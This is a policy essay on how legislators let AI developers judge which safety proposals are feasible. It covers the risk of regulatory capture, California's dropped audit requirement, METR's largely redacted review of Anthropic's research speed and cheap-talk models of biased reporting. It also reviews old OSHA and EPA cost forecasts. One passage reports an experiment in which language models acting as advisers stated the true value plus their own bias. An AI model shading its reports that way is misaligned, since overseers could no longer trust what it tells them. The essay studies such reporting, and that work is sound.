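# Letting industry judge which AI safety proposals are feasible, and the risk of capture

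## Why developers are asked what is feasible, and what capture would mean

A developer, meaning a company that trains advanced general-purpose AI models, knows how its systems behave, what its tests can detect and how long a new precaution would take to put in place. Legislators, officials and standards committees therefore ask developers which safety proposals would work, and they keep, weaken or drop proposals partly based on the answers. Any step at which they do this is a feasibility screen. But developers would also bear the burden of strict measures, meaning those that would constrain them more than the alternatives under consideration. This creates a worry about regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry acts to steer rules away from the public interest and towards its own.

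California's attempt to require outside audits is an example of feasibility screening. In 2024 the state's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to assess each model's risks, subject to a third-party audit, before releasing it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a group of experts to advise on a replacement. The group published a draft report and took public comments in March 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in its July analysis of the successor bill, SB 53, reported that commenters had described AI auditing as an immature field without agreed evaluation standards, in which auditors struggled to get access to the models. The experts still recommended outside assessment, but SB 53 had no audit requirement when it reached the committee.

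The committee restored a milder audit requirement. Large developers would have to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they were following their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 so that the auditing market had time to grow. Members approved the amended bill without a dissenting vote, over renewed objections from the technology industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). The audit requirement was removed by September, and SB 53 became law without it. In a second analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed it first among the provisions cut or narrowed "to address opposition concerns".

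Similarly, New York legislators passed an audit requirement but lost it during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Illinois, however, has a law, signed in July 2026, that requires the largest developers to undergo a yearly outside audit from January 2028 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), two years earlier than the date California had abandoned. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) knew of no other AI law in the United States with this requirement.

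Even Illinois adopted only part of the proposal. SB 1047 had tied the audit to a model's release, whereas the Illinois auditor checks whether a company follows its own published framework. Scott Wisor, who helped shape the Illinois bill for the advocacy group Secure AI, says in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) that a company could do everything its framework promises, have the auditor confirm it, and still release something risky.

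### Four meanings of "feasible"

People who called the audit unworkable meant different things. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues distinguish technical feasibility, whether engineers have agreed solutions that would let anyone comply, from institutional feasibility, whether the government has the capacity to develop the rule and carry it out. They set aside political feasibility, whether Congress would pass the rule. The distinction is useful but mainly reflects the regulator's perspective. A developer that calls a measure infeasible may mean that nobody knows how to do it, that it costs too much, that rivals would pull ahead, or that its current staff cannot do it by the proposed date.

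Some requirements are technically impossible to meet. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. A company can do that while the model runs only on its own servers. Once it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), other people have copies that no one can recall. The Assembly committee accepted this limit. Whether an audit is feasible depends on what the auditor has to certify. An auditor can check that a company ran the tests it promised mostly through records and interviews. Certifying that a model is safe is much harder, because the standards for judging safety are disputed.

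Guha and colleagues describe audits as effective but expensive, though how heavy the expense is depends on the developer's size. The developers California meant to regulate spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training, and a yearly check of their paperwork would cost little by comparison. The same check might bankrupt a start-up. Legislators can deal with this by exempting small firms, and SB 53 eventually reserved its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

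Competition works differently, because the obstacle can vanish when a rule becomes binding. A company that holds back a finished model for an outside audit, while its rivals do not, loses weeks or months of sales. If all of them must wait, none falls behind the others. Anthropic used this reasoning in its letter supporting SB 53, which the Assembly committee reprinted: without common transparency rules, laboratories could face "growing incentives to dial back" their safety programmes in order to compete. So a developer can truthfully report that it cannot afford to adopt a measure alone and also support a law that imposes the measure on everyone. (Rivals beyond the law's reach remain a problem, and a state law reaches less far than a federal one.)

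The complaint about auditors in 2025 was mainly about staff and deadlines. There were too few qualified people, and they had no settled methods. These problems can be solved with time, and requiring audits by law may speed that up, since auditors have little reason to train for work that nobody has to buy. The Assembly committee argued that it was appropriate for government to foster such a market, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights expects the Illinois law to do so. Virginia is moving more slowly. DLA Piper notes that a new law there requires state officials to study the feasibility of independent verifiers first.

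The largest developers could therefore afford a pre-release audit in 2025, but adopting one alone would have put any of them at a competitive disadvantage. Auditors would also be in short supply for some years, and the audit was technically doubtful if the auditor had to vouch for the model's safety. Calling the audit "not feasible" hides these differences, which matter because the remedies differ. Exemptions deal with cost, a rule that applies to every developer deals with competition, and a later start deals with the shortage of auditors. Only technical impossibility leaves legislators nothing to adjust. In California, the committee had already offered a later start, and the recorded reason for removing the audit was opposition, which concerns political feasibility rather than the other four kinds.

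### Who does the screening

Screening takes place in four kinds of setting, and the developer's answer carries a different weight in each.

Under self-regulation, firms write and enforce their own rules, individually or through a joint body. In AI, these rules usually take the form of a safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it will test its models and what it will do if they prove dangerous. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft all have one. The developer decides for itself which measures are feasible, and outsiders see only the measures it adopts and may learn little even about those. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights complains that several laboratories make commitments too vague to audit, such as that the company "may" consult outside experts.

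In standard-setting, committees write technical specifications, usually by consensus and usually with many industry members. Their work can decide whether some other rule looks feasible. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, opposed the Illinois audit, arguing that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them. California has since moved to supply its own standards. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published in October 2026 by the campaign group Transparency Coalition, reports that under California's new law a state agency will convene stakeholder groups to set standards and procedures for auditors. Those groups will have a large influence on how demanding a California audit is.

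In co-regulation, a public authority sets the duty and industry helps write the detailed rules for meeting it, as with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. SB 53 is structured the same way, since the state requires a framework and the developer decides most of what goes into it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee, told colleagues that developers "will be defining their own safety protocols" and would then have to follow them, Bloomberg Law reported. A developer that writes its own protocols is unlikely to commit to anything infeasible, but it is also unlikely to commit to feasible measures it would rather avoid.

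In a stakeholder review, firms, researchers, campaign groups and others comment on a draft, and the drafters decide whose objections to accept. California held one in March 2025. Anyone can comment, but writing a comment that is useful to a technical drafter takes time and expertise, and companies with policy departments have more of both.

### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the theory of capture its best-known form in 1971. He wrote that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which then operates "primarily for its benefit". He also expected industries to use the state's power to keep newcomers out. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) applies the theory to technology law and argues that capture happens because a few firms each stand to gain or lose a great deal from a rule, so they organise. The public's interest may be larger in total, but it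 is spread so thinly that few people act on it.

That last point makes a developer's support for regulation as open to suspicion as its resistance. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois bill, and in September 2026 OpenAI endorsed a federal audit requirement for the first time, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A reader of Stigler would ask whether the audit requirement hurts smaller competitors. Guha and colleagues warn that some AI rules could entrench the leading firms. But the Illinois law applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the direct burden falls on large companies, including the two that backed it.

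If support and opposition can both pass for evidence of capture, the charge is too easy to make. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss (2013) tried to tighten it. A case must meet every part of their definition, which New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes in full. Regulation must move away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest, and must do so "consistently or repeatedly", so a single bad decision is not enough. The industry must also have caused the shift by its own "intent and action". By this test, a rule that suits the industry is not by itself proof of capture, because the rule may suit the public too, or the industry may not have brought it about.

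California's removal of the audit requirement does not clearly count as capture. Industry groups acted, and the bill changed in their favor. The same happened in New York, which begins to look like a pattern, but the opposite happened in Illinois. Harm to the public interest is the hardest part to establish. If competent auditors could not have existed by 2030, the public lost little when the legislature removed the requirement.

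Well-funded parties can also capture a regulator by overloading it with information. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010), which studies pollution rules in the United States, introduces a narrow sense of "information capture". It is the use of excessive information, and the burden of dealing with it, to gain control over what a regulator decides. The law obliges an American agency to consider every comment it receives and places almost no limit on what people may send. Well-funded parties send letters, technical memoranda, formal comments and petitions for reconsideration. Agency staff struggle to keep up, and groups with less money stop reading, then stop taking part. The regulator then hears mainly from the well-funded side, which can win by wearing the others down without persuading anyone.

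In AI, too little information matters at least as much as too much, because developers hold most of the evidence about their own models and can choose what to release. Information capture can be defined more widely to cover both withholding information and supplying too much of it, as capture through control of the technical information on which rule-makers depend. Both senses fit awkwardly with Carpenter and Moss's account of capture, which requires intent. Wagner holds that information capture can happen when officials are determined to resist it, or even when the dominant firms are not trying to manipulate anyone. If nobody intended the result, it does not count as capture on Carpenter and Moss's account, though the public may be just as badly off.

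### The developers' case and the critics' case

Developers and their allies base their case on knowledge that regulators lack. Dickinson argues that legislatures and agencies cannot gather the detailed, local, constantly changing information that good technical rules would require, and that in a field as fast as AI they end up guessing. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. Anthropic's letter praised SB 53 for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. On this view, only the people who run the systems can tell a workable precaution from one that merely sounds good, and a rule that nobody can follow protects no one and discredits the next proposal. Guha and colleagues,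 who are academics, share part of the concern, warning that rules made without regard to compliance risk becoming window dressing or doing harm. Reiss (2014) argues that regular contact with industry can also improve an agency's information and the industry's compliance, and can prevent unintended consequences.

Critics argue that those who bear the cost of an option should not decide whether it stays on the list, because even honest people in that position will find more reasons against expensive options than against cheap ones. The Assembly committee compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. The former telecommunications regulator Tom Wheeler takes the same position in the title of his article, *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*.

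Both sides think the companies have the crucial information. Developers infer that rule-makers should defer to them, while the experts Newsom convened inferred that the companies should have to disclose what they know. Those experts also doubted that the companies know enough. In a passage the committee quoted, they wrote that "developers alone are simply inadequate at fully understanding the technology", above all its risks and harms. That seems right about harms, which mostly happen outside the company. It is less persuasive about engineering questions, such as how long a test takes to run, where the developer's word deserves more weight. Dickinson's argument does not support deference to developers either, because he expects the largest companies to shape any rules written for them. He concludes that legislators should write few rules specific to new technologies.

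The industry is divided. In Illinois, trade associations called a bill's proposed audit premature, but two of the leading laboratories that would undergo the audit endorsed the bill. A legislator who asked only the associations would have heard that the audit could not yet work.

### When filtering does harm

Every feasibility screen rejects some proposals, and a good one rejects the unworkable ones. Anyone who calls the screening harmful has to show that it rejects strict measures more often than mild ones, and more often than an independent judge of feasibility would.

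The first comparison is weak evidence of bias by itself, because strict measures are often harder to carry out. Suppose a legislature considers twenty strict measures and twenty mild ones, and drops ten of the strict and four of the mild. If an engineer with no stake in the outcome, given the same facts and deadlines, would have dropped eight of those strict measures and the same four mild ones, then most of the difference reflects real difficulty. The harm is limited to the two strict measures the engineer would have kept. If the engineer would have dropped all ten, none of the filtering was harmful, even though it removed more strict measures than mild ones.

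A tally must count proposals that were weakened as well as those that were dropped. One that recorded the audit as "kept" in Illinois would miss its change from a check tied to a model's release to a yearly check on a company's promises. The judge must also work with a stated definition of "feasible". An outsider can investigate whether the largest developers could do something by 2030 if the law bound all of them, but can't investigate whether it is "feasible" when the word is left undefined.

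This criterion is broader than the Carpenter and Moss test because it does not depend on intent. It covers sincere mistakes and the unplanned excess of paperwork that Wagner describes, as well as deliberate lobbying. An independent judge is hard to find, however. Specialists without a financial stake could fill the role, but many of the people who understand these systems work for developers or hope to. Another option is to watch what happens in a place that adopts the measure anyway, as Illinois will from 2028. If competent auditors appear and complete their work there, California's decision to give up an audit due in 2030 will look like harmful filtering. If developers search in good faith and cannot find such auditors, the trade associations' objection will have had some merit.

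## Why a developer's report of what is feasible may be skewed

A developer can slant its report of what is feasible without outsiders being able to show that it did, because it has a stake in the answer and holds evidence they can't see. Neither the stake nor the private evidence would matter much alone, since officials could correct a self-interested answer if the evidence were public, and could trust a developer that had nothing to lose.

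### How much outsiders cannot see

In autumn 2026 METR, a nonprofit group that evaluates AI models, investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The pace of development affects feasibility because it determines how long a review or audit can take. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, whom Anthropic did not pay, worked at the company for more than eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

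Some well-informed outsiders had expected much less. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at released models could still have argued that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. Only the company had the data on unreleased models, which ruled that argument out.

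Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR says the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated reason was that the material "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and list which important evidence it could not discuss.

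Commercial secrecy is a plausible reason for a company to withhold details of its research, because a rival that learned which methods were working could copy them. It would also suit a company with something to hide, and outsiders can't tell the two cases apart. A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's report on its AI research. On 4 December Pip White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf, while accepting that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied under the same title that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish the material, and asked to see it in confidence by 11 December. Byrne's argument is stronger, because a parliamentary committee does not build AI models, so the company's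 reason applies to it only through the risk of a leak.

None of this suggests that Anthropic misled METR. The company broadly accepted conclusions that White called "serious". Better access also would not have settled every question. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and left researchers on both sides uncertain.

An earlier document, Anthropic's public risk report of August, is more troubling because it suggests how a summary can be literally true yet lean one way. It acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the report's private version put the central estimate just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private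 indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The difference affected how people read the company's safety commitments. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

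### What a self-interested report can convey

A reader who is told "less than two" learns that the true figure is below two, but not how far below. Economic theory predicts that self-interested reports will often be imprecise in this way. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses what happens when an informed party advises a decision-maker whose interests differ somewhat from its own. Economists call such advice cheap talk when the message costs nothing to send and the listener cannot verify it.

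Applied to a feasibility screen, the model runs as follows. Let t be the strictest rule the firm could actually meet, on a scale from 0 (no constraint) to 1 (the strictest rule under consideration). The firm knows t. The rule-maker knows only that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The firm sends a message, and the rule-maker then sets a rule. The rule-maker wants a rule equal to t, while the firm wants t minus b, where b is the amount of slack it would like. Both know b, and each loses the square of the distance between the actual rule and the one it wanted. (Crawford and Sobel's adviser is usually described as wanting a higher number than the decision-maker does. Turning the scale upside down changes nothing in the mathematics.)

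Suppose b is 0.05 and the rule-maker takes the firm at its word. A firm that could manage 0.80 reports 0.75 and gets exactly what it wants. The rule-maker, who knows about the slack, starts adding 0.05 to every report, so the firm reports 0.70, and the rule-maker has to adjust again. No exact number can survive this. A vague message can, because it leaves no room for a small lie. If the only choices are "a lot" and "a little", a firm that says "a little" when the truth is "a lot" may end up with a rule much laxer than even it would like. (The firm dislikes excessive laxity in this model, perhaps because an accident would ruin it too.)

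The scale therefore breaks into intervals, and the firm reports only which interval t lies in. The rule-maker then sets the rule at that interval's midpoint. When t is at a boundary, the firm must be indifferent between the two neighbouring rules, or it would misreport when t was close to that boundary. This condition makes each interval longer than the one above it by 4b. If there are N intervals and the shortest has length s, their lengths add up to Ns + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. Since s must be positive, N intervals fit only when 2N(N−1)b is below 1.

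When b is 0.05, three intervals are possible because they give 0.6, which is below the limit of 1. Four are not possible because they give 1.2. The shortest interval has length 0.4 divided by 3, or about 0.13, and the other two have lengths of about 0.33 and 0.53.

| Strictest rule the firm could meet | What its message amounts to | Rule that follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.53 | "Little of this is feasible" | 0.27 |
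| 0.53 to 0.87 | "A fair amount is feasible" | 0.70 |
| 0.87 to 1 | "Nearly all of it is feasible" | 0.93 |

At the first boundary, where t is 0.53, the firm would like a rule of 0.48. This is about 0.22 away from both 0.27 and 0.70, the rules that would follow from its two messages, so it gains nothing by switching between them. When b reaches 0.25, even two intervals are too many, because they give exactly 1 and the value must be below 1. The firm's message then carries no information, so the rule-maker sets 0.5 whatever the firm says.

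"This is infeasible" is a much vaguer claim than "this is feasible", because the first covers more than half the scale and the second little more than an eighth. A firm that admits it could meet a demanding rule is speaking against its own interest, and the rule-maker can set a rule close to what the firm can do. A firm that says it can't comply might be able to do almost nothing or half of what is proposed. This vagueness hurts honest firms too. A firm that could manage only 0.10 sends the same message as one that could manage 0.50, and so faces a rule of 0.27 that it cannot meet.

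Consultation does not necessarily make rules too lax. In the example, the rule-maker allows for the firm's bias, so the average rule is 0.5, exactly the average of what firms can do. The report is still useful because it cuts the expected squared error from 0.083 to 0.016. Rules become too lax when officials underestimate the bias, b. A rule-maker who believes the firm has no stake will take its figures literally and set the rule 0.05 too low every time.

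Developers could cite this model in support of self-regulation. If the rule-maker let the firm choose, the rule would fall 0.05 short of what was feasible, for a squared error of at most 0.0025, less than a sixth of the error under consultation. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 4*, a graduate lecture on cheap talk, that delegating a decision makes more outcomes possible because the listener's response no longer has to be credible. But the comparison treats a rule that is slightly too lax as no worse than one that is slightly too strict, which few people would accept where the danger is catastrophic. It also requires the firm's bias, b, to be small, and the firm knows the size of b better than anyone.

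*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) reviews laboratory studies in which participants revealed less as interests diverged, but often still more than the theory predicts. In the paper's own experiment, eight language models played the adviser and mostly stated the true value plus their bias. A listener who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the true value, so this exaggeration gains the adviser nothing.

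The difference in precision between the two messages can also reverse. *Communication with endogenous information acquisition* (Pei, 2015) studies an adviser who must spend resources to learn and chooses what to find out before giving advice. This adviser passes on everything it learns, but it can choose to learn about some possibilities in finer detail than others. In one version, an adviser who favours larger actions can be more precise when recommending a larger one. By the same logic, a developer that prefers lax rules and chooses which studies to fund might have exact evidence that a measure would fail but only a rough idea of what would succeed. Officials should therefore ask what the developer chose not to study before they treat detail as a sign of candour.

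### Why a firm may hide success

A developer deals with officials year after year, unlike the firm in Crawford and Sobel's model, which reports once. What the developer admits this year affects what officials ask for next year. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and they knew it from Soviet planning. A factory that beat its target could expect a higher one the following year, so managers learned to hide some capacity.

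Suppose officials believe a demanding safety test is impossible, but a developer finds a way to run it for $3 million per model. Announcing the method would bring the developer goodwill worth $5 million, but if officials then required the test on its next four models, it would spend $12 million on testing. In that case, it would do better to stay silent. It would have done better still not to look for the method, because it could then say truthfully that it knows of no way to comply, and there would be no records of a hidden success for an investigator to find.

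The prospect of future demands has the same effect as increasing b, the slack the firm wants. If it raises b from 0.05 to 0.10, the number of messages falls from three to two, with the boundary between them at 0.70, so "Little of this is feasible" covers 70% of the scale.

Anthropic's dealings with Parliament partly fit this pattern. The company gave METR access that METR called unprecedented, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, and within a month a parliamentary committee asked for the rest of the resulting report. A developer that had admitted no evaluators would have had no report to hand over. The committee's request was reasonable, but other companies deciding whether to admit evaluators will have noticed it.

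### When a firm wants the stricter rule

The ratchet discourages a firm from revealing success only if the resulting rule would leave it worse off. A firm that can comply more cheaply than its competitors may want officials to know this and to impose the measure on everyone. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described the general strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A dominant firm can profit from a change that raises its own costs if the market price rises by more than its cost per unit does.

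If an outside audit costs every developer $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05% of it on the audit, while a company with $50 million would spend 10%. If the smaller company closes and its customers bring the larger one an extra $6 million in profit, that more than covers the larger company's audit for the year.

Critics suspect large AI developers of favouring rules that hold back their rivals. Dickinson argues that technology-specific rules entrench incumbents and can push innovation towards less regulated fields, even when those fields are no more promising. Whether the suspicion is justified depends on the measure. An exemption for small firms, like the revenue threshold in Illinois, removes much of the incumbents' advantage. A harder case is the "speed limit" on AI systems improving their own successors, which White's letter says Anthropic's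 chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed. Such a limit would bind the fastest company first, which makes it less plausible that a leader wants it in order to hold others back. The suspicion would be more plausible if legislators set the limit so that the leader kept its existing lead while everyone behind it had to slow down.

This incentive complicates the lesson from cheap talk. A company's claim that a proposal is feasible is more credible only if the company would bear at least as much of the burden as its competitors. If it expects to gain from the proposal, its claim is as self-serving as a claim of incapacity from a company that expects to lose.

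If officials screen proposals by asking developers what is feasible, they select measures by how little they burden the developers consulted, which is a poor guide to strictness. A ban on publishing model weights is about as strict as a rule can be for a company whose business depends on open models, but it changes nothing for a company that already keeps its weights secret. If officials consult only the second kind of company, the ban will look feasible. Meanwhile, a measure that restricts nobody's research or releases, such as giving a legislature confidential access to internal research data, may fail because the leading company has the most secrets to lose. Since this kind of screening can let strict measures through and stop mild ones, counting how many strict measures survive would miss part of its bias.

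### What makes a report more trustworthy

All these effects weaken when somebody can check the facts. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on whether AI could automate research, and found that the company had counted one missing survey response as a negative answer, an error that readers of a summary could not have caught. METR also judged the report's evidence inadequate to support its conclusion that the risk was very low, although it agreed with that conclusion because of other evidence. But such checks depend on the developer's consent. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the company, which would remove the need for its consent.

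Officials can learn from a developer's silence if developers can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. A developer that cannot implement a measure will show its evidence to get a laxer rule. Officials can then infer that the developers who stay silent can do somewhat more. This gives the least capable of those developers a reason to come forward too, and so on, until officials can take silence to mean that the measure is feasible. They should draw the same inference when a company calls a measure infeasible but does not provide evidence it could easily provide. The inference fails when a company has another reason to stay silent, as developers with trade secrets nearly always do.

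Rivals with opposed interests can expose each other's exaggerations because they understand the technology. Wolitzky describes an arrangement in which the decision-maker asks two informed advisers and, if they disagree, chooses something both dislike. Neither then gains by lying while the other tells the truth. Wolitzky warns that a suitably unpleasant option may not exist. Competing developers are also less opposed than they look, because most want to avoid the same expense. Consulting more of them can even lead each to exaggerate more. If an official averages ten replies, a firm that wants to lower the average by 0.05 has to lower its own figure by 0.5.

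Officials can still learn from a single developer with no opponent if they ask it to compare measures. Wolitzky's lecture includes an example from the economists Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh, in which a seller who only wants to make a sale can still credibly tell a buyer which of two goods is better. Similarly, a developer that dislikes two proposals equally has no reason to lie about which is more workable. But it will seldom dislike them equally, so its ranking will partly reflect which one it would rather avoid.

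Penalties for false reports discourage exaggeration. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from lying without consequence to being unable to lie, with most real communication in between. A penalty's effect on a developer depends on the odds of detection. A one-in-ten chance of a $1 million fine costs $100,000 on average, which is little to a company that saves $5 million by delaying a measure. Penalties also work better against precise statements. An investigator can disprove a claim that a test takes ninety days, but nobody can disprove "infeasible" when the speaker never said whether it meant impossible, expensive or inconvenient. A developer that fears a fine may therefore become vaguer without becoming more honest. Officials can also check a company's past claims of infeasibility, and the company loses some credibility if those claims proved wrong.

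Employees who speak as individuals would not pay for a measure out of their own budget, and some care a good deal about whether it succeeds. But they may own shares in the company or owe it confidentiality. METR interviewed such employees at Anthropic, but the company kept the right to redact non-public information they supplied. Surveying staff is not an easy substitute for interviews. METR criticised Anthropic's February survey of its employees for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys.

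## How accurate claims of infeasibility have been

Officials who doubt a company's claim that nobody can comply with a rule can check how similar claims turned out. Few AI rules have been in force long enough to test such claims, but those made about American pollution and workplace-safety rules can be checked back to the 1970s. Industries often overstated costs and wrongly predicted closures. Their claims were more accurate when they objected to a deadline, or when compliance depended on others, such as suppliers or inspectors, who turned out not to be ready.

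### Predicted and actual costs

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared cost forecasts by regulators, mostly American, for 28 rules with the findings of later studies. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for 3. For the other 11, it was roughly right or there was too little evidence to tell.

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson explain how they judged accuracy in an earlier version (1999), which covered 25 rules. They included a rule if an agency had forecast its cost and somebody, usually an academic, had later worked out the actual cost in some detail. They called a forecast accurate if the actual cost fell within the forecast's stated margin of error or within 25% of the forecast.

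These forecasts came from officials. Harrington and colleagues left out industry's own forecasts, in which they thought bias was "perhaps to be expected", and the evidence on those is more limited. They cite a 1980 study by the consultants Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett, which compared both officials' and industry's forecasts with what whole sectors spent on pollution equipment. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made forecasts that ranged from 26% too low to 156% too high, and more were too high than too low. Industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. In the best-known example, acid rain, early industry estimates put the cost of cutting sulphur dioxide at up to $1,500 a ton, but by 1999 a permit to emit a ton sold for about $150. Railway deregulation had meanwhile reduced emissions independently of the EPA's rule, so exaggeration does not explain the whole gap.

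A rule can also cost less than predicted because it achieved less than planned. Harrington and colleagues found that the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, underestimated the cost of each unit of pollution removed about as often as they overestimated it. Their estimates of total cost were too high largely because they had overestimated how much pollution or exposure the rules would remove. Industry spent far less than expected on OSHA's 1976 rule for coke ovens, for instance, mainly because many plants did not fully comply. Citing that rule as a false alarm treats noncompliance as evidence that compliance was cheap. The clear exception is rules that work through permits or fees and let firms find their own cheapest method. Agencies overestimated the unit cost of seven of the eight such rules in the sample.

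Softened rules and delays also make old warnings look less accurate than they were. Agencies often soften a rule late in the process without updating the forecast, so researchers end up comparing the predicted cost of a strict rule with the actual cost of a milder one. An industry that predicts ruin, wins two extra years and then complies cheaply may have been right about what immediate compliance would have cost. During the two years in which the EPA was drafting its rule on CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, companies put great effort into finding substitutes. But delay does not always lower costs. The EPA's vehicle inspection programme started long after its 1992 deadline and still cost more than the agency had forecast.

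### Eight workplace rules

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995) covers fewer cases in more detail. The office, which advised Congress on technical questions, examined what the affected industries did after each of eight OSHA rules passed. It relied on published case studies for three rules and commissioned new research on the other five. Most of the eight were among OSHA's more controversial rules, so they are not a typical sample, but they are the kind of rules whose feasibility people dispute.

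| Rule and industry studied | Forecast cost | Actual cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, plastics (1974) | About $1 billion in total | $228–278 million | Industry complied within 18 months |
| Cotton dust, textile mills (1978) | $280 million a year | $83 million a year | Mills cut dust as they modernised |
| Lead, secondary smelters (1978) | $150 million in equipment | $20 million at most | Most plants still over the limit in 1994 |
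| Ethylene oxide, hospitals (1984) | $23.7 million a year | Somewhat more | Most hospitals went well below the limit |
| Formaldehyde, metal foundries (1987) | $11.4 million a year | $6 million a year | Most foundries switched to different resins |
| Grain handling (1987) | $41–69 million a year | Unknown | Few if any closures |
| Power presses (1988) | $49–77 million a year | Too little uptake to measure | Almost nobody used the new option |
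| Powered platforms on tall buildings (1989) | Net saving of $1.7 million a year | Between a $0.6 million saving and a $0.4 million cost | Fewer towers went up than expected |

The forecasts in the table are OSHA's, except the vinyl chloride figure, which came from its consultant. Industry's own claims were mostly about whether firms could survive the rules, and those claims had a poor record. Foundries and grain handlers warned of closures, but few happened. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that OSHA was usually right when it judged a rule feasible.

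OSHA's cost forecasts tended to be too high because the agency, expecting to defend each rule in court, based them on equipment that everyone agreed would work. For the foundries, this meant fans and enclosures. Most foundries instead bought resins that gave off less formaldehyde, which were already on sale and cheaper than ventilation. The few that did install ventilation paid considerably more than OSHA had predicted.

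### Vinyl chloride

Manufacturers make PVC plastic from a gas called vinyl chloride. In January 1974 the manufacturer B. F. Goodrich told federal health officials that three workers from its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma, an extremely rare liver cancer. The limit in American plants was then 500 parts of the gas per million parts of air. OSHA cut it to 50 in April as an emergency measure. Within days, a study sponsored by the industry's trade association found the same cancer in mice that had breathed 50 parts per million. OSHA then proposed to allow no detectable exposure, which in practice meant about 1 part per million.

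*Vinyl Chloride Costs On Safety Seen High* (Rolman, 1974) reports that at the hearings in June, a vice president of Tenneco, a large producer, called the proposed vinyl chloride limit "unrealistic and impossible". He thought it would take two to three years to reach a level five times as high. The industry warned that 2.2 million jobs would be lost if the manufacture of vinyl chloride products shut down. It also proposed a gentler schedule, which *The Wall Street Journal* reported the same week: PVC plants would start with a ceiling of 40 parts per million, and plants handling the raw gas would come down to 10 parts per million by 1977.

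OSHA's consultant, Foster D. Snell, largely agreed with the industry. *Society of the Plastics Industry v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975), the Second Circuit's ruling on the industry's legal challenge, describes its findings. Snell thought engineering could not reliably bring PVC plants below an average of 10 to 15 parts per million. It thought plants making the gas could reach 2 to 5 while raising the price only from 7.41 to 7.69 cents a pound, but that reaching the no-detectable level would raise it to 12.71 cents. Snell gathered its information mainly by visiting plants and companies, so its assessment was less independent of the industry than it seemed.

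OSHA set the limit at 1 part per million anyway, averaged over eight hours. It pointed out that no plant had yet tried every available control, so any estimate of the lowest achievable level, including the industry's, was partly guesswork. Goodrich had already cut average exposure in several plants from 35–40 parts per million to 12–13 within the year. OSHA conceded that some jobs would not reach 1 part per million soon, but it expected most jobs to meet the limit most of the time and required respirators for the rest. The judges upheld the rule and told the producers they "simply need more faith in their own technological potentialities".

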